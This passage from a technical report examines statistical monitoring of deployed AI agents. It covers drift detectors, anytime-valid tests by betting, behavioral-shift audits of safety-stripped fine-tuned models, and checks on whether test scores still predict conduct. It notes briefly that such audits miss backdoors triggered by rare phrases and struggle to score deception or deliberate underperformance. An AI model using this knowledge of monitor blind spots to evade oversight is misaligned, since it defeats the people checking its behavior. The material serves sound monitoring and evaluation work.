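The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ scores, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. When ADWIN finds such a split, it discards the older part. While nothing changes, the window grows and the comparison becomes more precise.

The user therefore doesn't have to guess how fast change will come, and the method detects both rises and falls. However, it is slow to detect small changes. With δ at 0.05 and 1,000 stable games in the window, a 10-point difference crosses the limit only after about 1,600 new games, while a 30-point difference takes about 70. ADWIN, unlike DDM, detects changes faster after a longer stable period. After 10,000 stable games, the 10-point difference takes about 730 new games.

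ADWIN's other weakness, which follows from its main strength, is that it does not preserve a baseline. The algorithm discards everything before the split as soon as it confirms a drift, as *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) describes. Unless the engineers keep a separate copy of the scores from the original validation, they can no longer see how much the agent's behavior has changed since then.

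### Sudden and gradual change

The table summarizes the five detectors. The delays are for a sudden rise in defection from 30% to 40% after 1,000 stable games. The detectors have different false-alarm rates, so the delays do not rank them.

| Detector | Tuning choice | Delay (games) | Best suited to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | Limits and batch size | 420 | Large, sudden changes | Misses small, lasting changes |
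| CUSUM | Change to detect, threshold | 300 | Small changes that last | Slow if the change is smaller than planned |
| Page-Hinkley | Tolerance and threshold | Varies with both | Lasting changes, if the average is fixed | Running average absorbs the change |
| DDM | Warning and drift levels | 450 | Sudden changes early in monitoring | Slower after a long stable period |
| ADWIN | False-alarm limit δ | 1,600 | Large, sudden changes at an unknown time | Slow on small changes |

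Gradual change is harder for all of these detectors. If the defection rate climbed steadily from 30% to 40% over 1,000 games, CUSUM would raise the alarm only around the end of the climb. It would still do better than the Shewhart chart, because it adds up small deviations instead of discarding them.

Benchmark results don't support Page-Hinkley's reputation for handling gradual change. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025), a study of electrical signals from muscles, repeats that reputation, calling the method particularly effective for slower shifts.

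### Does any detector win in general?

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real-world datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times. They tested four kinds of change, each in a sudden and a gradual form, and scored detectors on missed changes and false alarms. The table shows the published ranks averaged over the four kinds of change, where 1 is the best possible rank and 14 the worst. It includes the two strongest detectors: SEED, which compares short-term with long-term statistics, and STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy.

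| Detector | Average rank, sudden | Average rank, gradual |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| STEPD | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| ADWIN | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| CUSUM | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| DDM | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Page-Hinkley | 11.9 | 11.0 |

ADWIN's position worsened for gradual changes of every kind, while DDM's improved. Page-Hinkley did badly in both forms, and tuning its settings didn't help.

A second benchmark, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and concluded that none was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but it raised many false alarms. SEED was also fast but prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Page-Hinkley's overall score was competitive in this benchmark, although Cerqueira and colleagues had found it ineffective.

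Part of the disagreement probably comes from the settings. Iovine and colleagues used every detector's default settings, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on the datasets they weren't testing it on, and attribute much of STEPD's success to this tuning. The two benchmarks also combine false alarms, missed changes and delay in different ways, and a detector that rarely raises an alarm will do well only if false alarms are penalized heavily.

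A detector's results also depend on the classifier that produces the errors. On one dataset with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found about 238,000 observations between false alarms when they paired DDM with a simple probabilistic classifier, and about 1,400 when they paired it with a decision tree. On a combined measure of false alarms, delay and missed changes, DDM ranked first of the three detectors with the probabilistic classifier and last with the decision tree.

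Neither benchmark used scores from AI agents, so a detector's high rank is weak evidence about how it would perform on the negotiator. Both also assume that true outcomes arrive immediately. Iovine and colleagues count only worsening performance as a reason for an alarm, but an unexpected improvement in behavior also means that the old score is wrong.

One result from Cerqueira and colleagues does apply to behavioral scores. A detector that watched only the classifier's inputs ranked first in every test where the arrangement of those inputs changed suddenly, but near the bottom when the researchers changed which outcome went with a given input. Re-measuring the negotiator's cooperation rate is similarly poor at detecting a change in which outcome goes with a given rate.

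The company can easily run its own benchmark for a game with two possible results. The engineers can feed a detector thousands of recorded games from an unchanged agent and count the false alarms. They can then add games from a version prompted to defect more often and measure how long the detector takes to flag the change. CUSUM is the natural first choice for detecting a change of known size in a simple rate, since its guarantees apply directly. ADWIN is a reasonable addition if the engineers don't know what size of change to expect.

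### Does an alarm mean that something changed?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A detector compares two stretches of data, and the drift it finds depends on where the data is split. Suppose the negotiator's cooperation rate declines steadily from 70% to 50% over 20 weeks. The first ten weeks average 65% and the last ten average 55%, so comparing the two halves shows a 10-point drop, although the rate fell by 20 points.

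They also object that people can rarely check whether an alarm was right, because real data don't come with a record of when they changed. Better accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the alarm was right either. In a well-known dataset of electricity prices, adding DDM raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4%, but predicting that each outcome would be the same as the last one was right 84.8% of the time. Across 11 datasets, models without a drift detector often did better than models with one.

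Both objections are valid, but the second is weaker for behavioral tests. Nobody can collect more electricity prices from last Tuesday, but engineers can have an agent play several hundred more games as soon as an alarm sounds. They should judge the alarm on the new games alone, because the games that triggered it probably exaggerate the change. They can't do this for alarms about kept deals, since the company can't produce more real contracts on demand.

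### Choosing a baseline for an agent that learns

The calculations so far assume that the agent normally stays the same. An agent with memory may change every day as it picks up new facts, and its operator may want it to.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this problem with five simulated agents built on GPT-4o mini. Each agent had a database of answers and could learn from the others by asking them questions. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed over time, like the answer to "What is the weather today?" On these ten, agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy, no better than chance, while agents that updated their memories did much better.

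To monitor the whole group, the researchers reduced its behavior to one number per round:

1. They put the same questions to every agent.
2. An embedding model converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers averaged these over repeated answers.
3. They measured the distance between every two sets of answers, whether the sets came from two agents or from one agent at two different times.
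4. They placed each agent at each time on a map, so that the distances on the map matched the measured distances as closely as possible.
5. They compared the group's positions at each time with its positions at every other time, and used these differences to arrange the times themselves along a single line.

They then applied a Shewhart chart to the position on this line. One version used fixed limits calculated from rounds 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the group drifted below the lower limit and triggered repeated alarms, although nothing was wrong. The other version recalculated the limits every round from the previous 200 rounds. These limits adjusted as the agents learned, and the group stayed mostly within them.

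Moving limits can also follow a harmful change if it is slow enough. Helm and colleagues found this in simulations and proved it under certain assumptions. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every harmful change. This is plausible because behavior alone doesn't directly show why it changed. But the conjecture remains unproven, and the proof for moving limits assumes that a healthy system's readings are independent and have a stable distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this wasn't true even in their own simulation.

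Their method also has two practical limitations. They calculated the positions from all rounds at once, so each position depended partly on later data that a live monitor wouldn't have. Like the endpoint checks in the previous section, the method also can't show whether the agents have become less cooperative. For the negotiator, a chart of the cooperation rate itself is easier to interpret.

### Keeping a frozen reference beside a moving one

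The usual remedy is to compare new scores with both the moving baseline, which detects abrupt changes, and a frozen reference from the original validation, which shows the total change since then. If cooperation slips from 70% to 50%, the comparison with the frozen reference will eventually show a 20-point gap, however long the change took.

The logic of combining fixed and moving limits is sound, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Helm and colleagues tested the two kinds of limits only separately. They suggest running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together, both with moving baselines, which might leave fewer harmful changes undetected, but they didn't test this either. Gower-Winter and colleagues mention an earlier detector that keeps several reference windows of different lengths, but they didn't include it in their experiments.

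Helm and colleagues warn that if an agent is already misbehaving during the period used as a frozen reference, its misbehavior becomes part of the standard for judging its later behavior. Running two monitors can also nearly double the number of false alarms.

A frozen reference, however, makes more sense for a company relying on an old score than for someone looking for an attack. Helm and colleagues count an alarm triggered by legitimate learning as false. But if the negotiator has learned, for good reasons, to cooperate in only 55% of games, the 70% measured in March is out of date and the company needs to know. The company should therefore use the frozen reference to check whether the old score still holds, while the engineers can use the moving baseline to find sudden faults, such as an unannounced model update.

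The engineers can separate learning from other causes by saving a copy of the agent's memory when they validate the agent. If the live agent now cooperates in 55% of games and an agent with the saved memory still cooperates in 70%, the difference probably comes from what the agent has learned. If both have fallen to 55%, the cause is more likely to be the model, its settings or the test.

The frozen reference will eventually need replacing, because an agent that has changed permanently would otherwise keep triggering alarms. Resetting the reference after every alarm would turn it into a moving baseline, so the company should replace it only after a revalidation and keep the old one on file.

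## How can a measure be checked again and again without false alarms piling up?

Engineers can check an agent as often as they like if they treat each new result as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. They start with one unit of imaginary money and raise an alarm only if their bets turn it into 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%. If the negotiating agent cooperated in 60% of games instead of 70% from the first game on, the alarm would take roughly 133 games. The guarantee holds only if no bet makes money on average while the claim is true, whatever the earlier results were. Agents that respond to earlier messages can easily violate this condition.

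### Why repeated checks go wrong

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Suppose the engineers test a fresh batch of games every week for 20 weeks and the agent never changes. The chance of no false alarm in 20 tests is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%.

If they instead retest all the games collected so far, the chance of a false alarm is lower, about 25%, because the tests share much of their data. But it rises with every further test, and reaches 100% if there is no end date. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, as *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) notes. The paper also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect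 more data.

People who monitor AI systems make the same mistake. Li examined a common check on an AI judge that retests the gap between the judge's grades and human grades after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on data in which nothing changed.

Dividing the 5% among the checks keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within the limit, but it makes each test less likely to detect a real change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this loss is substantial because such corrections ignore the overlap between the tests.

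### Betting against a claim

Testing by betting replaces the significance test with a series of bets. The claim being tested is that the agent still cooperates in at least 70% of games. Before each game, a gambler bets that the agent will defect. A defection multiplies the gambler's wealth by 4/3, and cooperation multiplies it by 6/7.

These factors are the ratios 0.4/0.3 and 0.6/0.7, whose logarithms CUSUM added up in the previous section.

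If the agent cooperates exactly 70% of the time, one game multiplies the gambler's expected wealth by

0.3 × 4/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

If it cooperates 80% of the time, the result is 0.95. Expected wealth therefore can't grow while the claim is true. No rule for when to stop can change this, just as no rule for leaving the table makes a fair casino game profitable.

The 5% limit follows from this. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If this happened more than 5% of the time with an unchanged agent, the gambler's expected wealth on stopping would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. In general, if the claim is true, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. The gambler's wealth is an e-process, meaning that it is never negative and, if the claim is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops.

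If cooperation has fallen to 60%, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.0226 per game, as the CUSUM sum did. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) approximates the waiting time as ln(1/α) divided by this growth rate. For α = 5%, that is 3.00/0.0226, or about 133 games. About half of such tests would end within roughly 100 games, but a fifth would take more than 200.

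This is far fewer than the 353 games per date in the earlier comparison of March and October, mainly because the bet treats the 70% baseline as exactly known. As with CUSUM, an error in the baseline can trigger an alarm when the agent has not changed.

### Choosing the bet

A poor bet can miss a real change, though it doesn't cause extra false alarms. When the engineers know what rate to expect after a change, the ratio used above makes wealth grow fastest. If they guess wrong, wealth may shrink even though the claim is false. The bet on a fall to 60% loses money in the long run unless cooperation drops below about 65%, so a fall to 67% might never raise an alarm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example of the same problem, in which the gambler bets on a rate of 0.80 when the true rate is 0.55.

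One remedy is to bet half the money on a fall to 60% and half on a fall to 65%. Detecting the larger fall then takes about 30 games longer, because the half bet on it must now grow 40-fold, but the test can detect the fall to 65% in about 640 games. The gambler can also use earlier results to adjust each bet, as long as the bet is final before its own result is known.

### A single test or a detector that restarts

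The estimate of 133 games applies only if the change is present from the first game. While the agent still cooperates 70% of the time, the gambler's wealth typically shrinks by about 2% per game. After 1,000 games, less than a billionth of the original wealth is likely to remain. If cooperation then falls to 60%, the gambler must first win back those losses, and the alarm takes about 1,090 more games. Learning the bet from past data doesn't avoid the problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) finds that a longer unchanged history lengthens the warm-up before evidence starts to grow.

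A detector can limit the effect of old losses by starting a new bet, with a new unit of money, before every game, since the newest bets start after those losses. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes combining these bets either by adding up their wealth or, as in CUSUM, by following the most successful one.

However, the guarantee is weaker because, as with CUSUM, even an unchanged agent will eventually trigger an alarm. A threshold of 20 guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 games apart on average. The earlier CUSUM used the equivalent of a threshold of 1,000, which is why it needed about 300 games rather than 133.

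A compromise is to divide a single unit among all possible starting dates. The gambler could put 1/2 on a bet starting in week 1, 1/6 on week 2, 1/12 on week 3 and, in general, 1/(j(j + 1)) on week j. These stakes add up to one, so the 5% limit holds forever. If the agent changes after ten weeks of 100 games each, the bet for week 11 starts with 1/132 and needs about 350 games to reach 20. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that keeping a lifetime limit typically makes the detection delay grow with the logarithm of the time before the change.

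A single test suits a question with an end date, such as whether the agent has become less cooperative during a three-month contract. If a new test starts each quarter, false alarms accumulate again, though to a lesser degree. Four independent tests a year give up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. For indefinite monitoring, a restarting detector is usually better, as long as the company can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

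### An audit for behavioral shift

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply testing by betting to a model's behavior. Their audit compares the current model with a baseline model:

1. Send the same new prompt to both models.
2. Score each reply from 0 to 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity.
3. Feed both scores to a small neural network, φ, which has learned from earlier scores how the two models differ. Its output must stay between −½ and ½.
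4. Multiply wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where b is the baseline model's score, b′ is the current model's score and ε is the tolerance.
5. Raise an alarm if wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores and continue.

Because the network learns the bet, nobody has to predict how behavior will change. It can also detect a change in the spread of scores even if their average stays the same.

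The tolerance allows for small differences. The distance between two models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the expected value of the numerator is at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε. Expected wealth therefore can't grow, and Ville's inequality applies.

To test the audit, the researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 samples per run, the audit detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. It needed fewer samples for more heavily altered versions.

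The researchers also compared each original model with itself only 24 times, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm per model. The mathematical proof is better evidence for the 5% limit than this experiment.

The audit can miss changes that appear only in rare situations, such as a backdoor that one particular phrase activates. It also requires a way to score the behavior, and deception and deliberate underperformance are hard to score.

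### Choosing the tolerance

With zero tolerance, an audit can raise an alarm over a harmless change in settings. Richter and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a difference that the user already accepts and using it as the tolerance. For toxicity, they set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, the distance produced by changing Llama 3's sampling settings. For translation, they used 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt.

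They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five versions became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a model that its developer had trained to refuse less. The audit flagged all five every time at low tolerances and stopped flagging them at high ones. In two settings it flagged a version in 3 of 24 runs even though the tolerance was larger than that version's estimated distance. Chance or an error in the estimate could explain this.

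To allow a 5-point change in cooperation, the company has to choose ε together with the cap on the network's output. For a yes-or-no score, the distance is the difference between the two rates multiplied by twice the cap. With the cap close to ½, a 5-point tolerance corresponds to an ε of about 0.05, and dividing by e^0.05 removes about 5% of the gambler's wealth per pair of games. If cooperation falls from 70% to 60% and the two versions choose independently, even the best bet gains only about 1.1% per pair, so the audit would be very unlikely to detect the fall. With a cap of 0.05, the same tolerance corresponds to an ε of 0.005, and detecting the fall takes about 1,100 pairs. The engineers should therefore try the audit on an artificially altered agent before relying on it.

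The tolerance should be larger than the variation the company considers harmless, but no larger than the largest change it can accept. For a company that can't accept losing more than 2.5 points in kept deals, the upper limit is the 5-point fall in cooperation from the earlier example. If harmless changes in settings move the score by more than 5 points, the company needs a better test or needs to keep the settings fixed. It should choose the tolerance before seeing the new results.

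### Alarms only for harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes. They track risk, the average loss, such as the share of deals the agent breaks.

Their method uses a confidence sequence, which gives a new range after each observation. The ranges have a chosen probability of all containing the true value. The gambler can build a confidence sequence by betting against every possible rate at once and keeping the rates that the bets have not ruled out. If the agent cooperates in 700 of 1,000 games, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. A simple confidence sequence, which spreads the bets evenly over all possible rates, gives a range from 64.7% to 75.0%. This range is wider because it allows for checking the results after every game.

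The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on current risk exceeds the upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance. Suppose the negotiator broke 25% of 1,000 deals at validation. The upper bound is about 28%, so with a 5-point tolerance the alarm sounds only when the company is confident that the agent now breaks more than 33%. Unlike the bet against an exact 70%, this rule allows for error in the baseline.

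In one experiment, researchers distorted images of handwritten digits and were willing to tolerate an increase of up to 10 points in a network's error rate. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a person. The apparent size of a change in the data is therefore a poor guide to its harm, as it was for changes at an endpoint.

When risk may drift, the method tracks average risk since monitoring began, so it too is slow to detect a rise after a long stable period. If the agent breaks 25% of its first 1,000 deals and 35% after that, the average takes another 1,000 deals to reach 30%, even before allowing for uncertainty.

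The method also needs true outcomes, which may be expensive or late. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend it by combining a few true labels with many predicted ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average predicted loss on unlabeled cases + (average true loss − average predicted loss) on labeled cases.

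The part in parentheses corrects the predictor's bias, so even a bad predictor can't raise the chance of a false alarm above the limit. A good predictor makes the estimate more precise.

The researchers monitored a small language model that received harder questions from step 200 onward, with one labeled and 15 unlabeled questions per step. Its risk passed the tolerance at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, a modest gain over the original method's 530. Both methods had a lenient false-alarm limit of 25%. Better predictors helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the average alarm came at step 450.

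The correction also accounts for defections that an AI judge misses because an updated agent words them more politely, as long as people label a random sample of current transcripts.

Li checks the judge against old items with fixed human grades, using a separate e-process. This check detected a silent change of judge version in all 60 runs and a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120. But it would not detect an unchanged judge misgrading outputs in the agent's new style, because the old items don't contain that style.

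### Choosing test cases along the way

Monitoring requires less labelling if engineers can choose which cases to examine as results come in. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use an AI judge to choose which prompts people should label. Their method tests whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. They can therefore conclude that any change is small, which the absence of an alarm wouldn't show. The method runs four one-sided tests, each with a threshold of 40 rather than 20, because two of the four hypotheses can be true at once.

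The method draws prompts with known probabilities and gives more weight to those it was unlikely to pick, which corrects for the uneven selection. Concentrating on prompts where the judge is unsure gives the rarely picked prompts large weights, and a surprising label on one of them could wipe out the gambler's money. Since wealth may never go negative, every bet has to stay small. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same restriction. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, concentrating on prompts where the judge was unsure required more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their method also samples prompts where the judge is confident but could be badly wrong, and it needed fewer labels than any alternative they tried.

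Other audits search for weaknesses. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) bet against the claim that a system performs acceptably on every group of cases that makes up at least 5% of its use. They tested this on software that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In simulations, an auditor given the weak spot in advance could prove a failure with 15 to 25 cases.

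Such an audit can't estimate average performance, because the auditor looks for difficult cases. A few dozen games might show that the negotiator treats debtors badly, but not whether its overall cooperation rate is still 70%. Passing the audit also means little if the auditor is bad at finding failures.

### Several dispositions at once

If the engineers monitor seven dispositions separately, the simplest correction raises each threshold from 20 to 140. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in one of them then takes about 219 games instead of 133.

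*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of combining the evidence. Averaging the gamblers' wealth works about as well as the simple correction when only one disposition has changed. Multiplying their wealth detects change much faster when many have changed. If all seven rates fell from 70% to 60%, the product would reach 20 after about 20 games per disposition. But if only one fell, the other six bets would lose money faster than that one gained it, and the product would shrink.

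Giving equal weight to the average and the product avoids having to guess how many dispositions will change. In simulations with 250 data streams, this detected changes nearly as fast as the better of the two options, whether few or many streams had changed. But multiplication requires the streams to be independent. If one conversation provides scores for several dispositions, averaging is safer because it remains valid when the scores are related.

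### Changes that nobody thought to score

An agent might start making veiled threats while its cooperation score stays the same. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns from text what has changed. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the text, and the detector bets that the answers have become more or less common than they were in a small set of older examples.

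The researchers tested the detector on restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The language model soon proposed checking whether a review mentioned ambiance, and the detector raised an alarm sooner than monitors with a fixed definition of change, including one that had been given a description of the right topic. The detector also flagged a known update to software that drafts clinical notes. It found that after the update doctors were less likely to restructure the drafts or cut unnecessary content, which matched what the doctors reported.

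This is a restarting detector, so it limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one. The limit is approximate because the older examples are a sample, but 30 of them were enough in the experiments. The detector also can't distinguish changes in the text that come from the agent from those that come from the people it deals with.

### When prompts depend on earlier answers

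All these methods require the gambler to choose each bet before seeing the result, and they assume that the scoring stays the same or that someone corrects for any changes. The proofs by Podkopaev and Ramdas and by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues also assume independent observations.

Betting doesn't require independent observations, but the claim being tested must hold at every step, given everything that has happened so far. A claim that the agent cooperates in 70% of games on average doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the agent cooperates with 90% of friendly suppliers and 50% of hostile ones, and meets equal numbers of each. If an early defection damages its reputation and every later supplier is hostile, an unchanged agent would trigger the alarm after about 45 games. The alarm would correctly detect that the agent now cooperates less, but the engineers would be wrong to take it as evidence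 that the agent's disposition had changed.

Betting on individual rounds is even riskier. If a single dispute keeps an agent retaliating throughout a ten-round game, the gambler's wealth grows by a factor of (4/3)¹⁰, or almost 18. The engineers should therefore place one bet per game and start each game with the same saved memory.

Zhou, Xie and Liu's method can safely choose prompts according to earlier answers because the probability of picking each prompt is known and can be corrected for. This correction isn't possible in a real negotiation, where nobody knows how likely the supplier was to send a different message.

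The engineers can instead make the claim more specific, for example by betting separately on how often the agent cooperates after a cooperative move and after a hostile one. This works only if nothing else about the history affects the agent's choice.

A more general solution is to give the old and new versions the same conversation history and compare their next replies. If the versions are identical, their replies have the same probabilities after any history, so a bet with zero tolerance remains fair. For a bet with a positive tolerance to remain fair, the difference between the versions must stay within that tolerance after every history, not just on average. The comparison also requires access to the old version, which a vendor may have withdrawn.

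## How can one show that a test score still predicts what agents do in deployment?

The only direct way to show that a test score still predicts conduct in deployment is to record forecasts in advance, wait for the outcomes and compare the two. Repeating the test isn't enough, because the link between score and conduct can weaken while the score stays the same. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed AI agents from a cooperation score to their later conduct with real clients. Tests of human ability have a longer record, which gives reason not to assume that validity lasts. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, found that the tests' predictions of performance weakened over time in 44 of 54 cases.

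### What a steady score can hide

In the first section's example, the engineers run one test game for each client brief. They forecast a 90% chance that the negotiating agent will keep the deal if it cooperates in the game, and a 40% chance if it defects. Three measures show whether such forecasts still hold.

The first is the correlation between test result and outcome. For two yes-or-no variables, it is

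r = (k₁ − k₀) × √[x(1 − x) / (y(1 − y))],

where k₁ and k₀ are the shares of deals kept after cooperation and after defection, x is the share of test games in which the agent cooperates, and y is the share of all deals it keeps.

The other two measures concern calibration, which is whether the forecasts match the actual rates. The calibration intercept, in its simplest form, is the average outcome minus the average forecast. The calibration slope shows how much outcomes differ when forecasts differ. With a slope of 1, deals whose forecasts are 50 points apart have actual rates that are also 50 points apart. Medical researchers usually calculate both measures on a log-odds scale, but percentages are easier to follow here.

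| Situation | Correlation | Calibration intercept (points) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 0.53 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Agent less cooperative | 0.52 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Link weaker | 0.18 | −21 | 0.4 |
| Both changed | 0.35 | −10 | 1.0 |

When the link weakens, all three measures reveal it, although the agent still cooperates in 70% of test games.

The last row shows why correlation alone is a poor guide. The correlation falls from 0.53 to 0.35 because the agent now cooperates in 90% of test games, so its test results vary little. Yet the share of kept deals is still 50 points higher when the agent cooperates in the test. The slope of 1 shows that the test separates good prospects from bad ones as well as before, and the engineers can repair the forecasts by subtracting 10 points. They can't fully repair forecasts with a slope of 0.4, because changing them to 60% and 40% would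 make them accurate again but much less informative.

A score can also lose its calibration while staying correlated with the outcome. EuroSCORE is a formula, built on operations from 1995, that estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012) applied its logistic version to patients who had surgery in 2010. The formula predicted that 7.6% would die, but 3.9% did, most likely because heart surgery had become safer. A hospital that checked only whether riskier patients had higher scores could have missed the overestimate, because halving every prediction doesn't change how the patients rank.

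The researchers fitted a new formula to 16,828 of the patients and tested it on the other 5,553. It predicted a death rate of 3.95%, close to the actual 4.18%. But all the patients came from the same few months, so the test could not show how long the new formula would stay accurate. Testing that requires held-back outcomes from a later period.

### Three time-lagged holdouts

Suppose an industry group wants to know whether cooperation scores predict deal-keeping across several hundred negotiating agents. The simplest design scores one cohort once and follows it:

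1. In March, score every agent and record its model version, settings, tools and memory.
2. Turn each score into a forecast of the share of deals the agent will keep, and store the forecasts where nobody can edit them.
3. Record how many deals each agent keeps among those it signs in April, in July and in October, and wait equally long for each group's outcomes.
4. Calculate the correlation, intercept and slope separately for each month.

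If the slope is 0.9 in April, 0.7 in July and 0.5 in October, the forecasts are getting worse. The wait before measuring outcomes should be the same for each month, because by December a deal signed in October has had less time to fail than one signed in April.

This design has two weaknesses. With a single cohort, the engineers can't tell whether the scores have become less predictive with age or October was an unusual month. Agents may also drop out. If operators withdraw the least cooperative ones over the summer, the rest will differ less from each other, and the correlation will fall even if the relationship between scores and behavior hasn't changed.

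A rolling origin addresses the first weakness. The engineers fit a forecasting rule to the first quarter's deals and test it on the second quarter's, then fit a new rule to the second quarter's deals and test it on the third's, and so on. Each rule may use only what people knew at the time of the forecast. If it takes three months to learn whether an agent kept a deal, a forecast made on July 1 can use only deals signed by the end of March.

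Testing each rule only on the next available quarter shows whether regular refitting works, but not whether a rule lasts. The engineers should also test every old rule on every later quarter. If older rules forecast worse than newer ones in every quarter tested, the rules are aging. If all the rules do badly in the fourth quarter, the cause is something about that quarter, such as harder bargaining in December.

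The third design holds back test items as well as outcomes:

1. Write 600 negotiation scenarios and divide them at random into three sets.
2. Use the first set in March and keep the other two away from every model and every outside server.
3. In October, test the agents on the first set again and on the second.
4. Check which set's scores better predict the deals the agents go on to keep.
5. From then on, treat the second set as exposed, and save the third for the next test.

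Writing all the scenarios at the start is important because if the engineers wrote new ones in October, a lower score might mean only that those were harder to cooperate in. Dividing the scenarios randomly makes the sets equally difficult on average.

### Leaked items or a changed agent?

The engineers separate two explanations for a change in score by running the March and October versions of the agent on both the old and new items. The table shows how often each version would cooperate under each explanation.

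| Agent and explanation | Old items | Sealed items |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 70% | 70% |
| October version, old items leaked | 80% | 70% |
| October version, more cooperative | 80% | 80% |
| October version, items leaked and less cooperative | 70% | 60% |

One can detect leakage by subtracting the March version's advantage on old items from the October version's. The difference is 10 points in both cases of leakage and zero when the agent has only become more cooperative. In the last row, someone who repeated the old test would conclude that nothing had changed, because the leak raises the score by exactly as much as the fall in cooperation lowers it.

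The March version is a control in case the sealed items are a little easier or harder. If the vendor has withdrawn that version, the engineers can still compare the October version's two scores, but they must assume that the random division produced equally hard sets. Detecting a 10-point advantage with all four combinations takes about 620 games per combination, because the chance errors of four scores add up.

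A clean result rules out leakage as the cause of a change in the score. It doesn't show that the score predicts anything, so the engineers still need step 4. Sealed items also don't protect against an agent that recognizes the general style of a test.

### How many agents are enough?

A change in validity is much harder to detect than a change in a score. To compare correlations from two independent groups, statisticians first transform each one with z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which makes its chance error depend almost only on the size of the group. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number of agents in each group is

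n = 2 × 2.8² / (z₁ − z₂)² + 3.

Distinguishing a validity of 0.5 from one of 0.3 (0.549 and 0.310 after the Fisher transformation) requires about 276 agents in each group. With 41 in each group, the comparison could reliably detect a drop from 0.5 only if validity fell to about −0.09. Following the same agents over time usually requires fewer agents, and how many fewer depends on how consistent each agent's conduct is.

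These agents must be independent, and deployments of the same model are not. Suppose 276 deployments run on 12 models, 23 on each. Every deployment has its model's test score, and the shares of deals kept correlate at 0.5 among deployments of the same model. The design effect is 1 + 22 × 0.5 = 12, so the 276 deployments provide as much information as 23 independent agents. Adding more deployments of the same 12 models hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 24 independent agents.

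Which observations count as independent depends on the claim the engineers want to make. To forecast one agent's next deals, they can count each deal, or each client if clients sign several. To make a claim about new deployments of a known model, they need many deployments of that model. To claim that cooperation scores predict the conduct of untested models, they need many models, preferably from different developers, since models that share training data or a common ancestor may also share faults.

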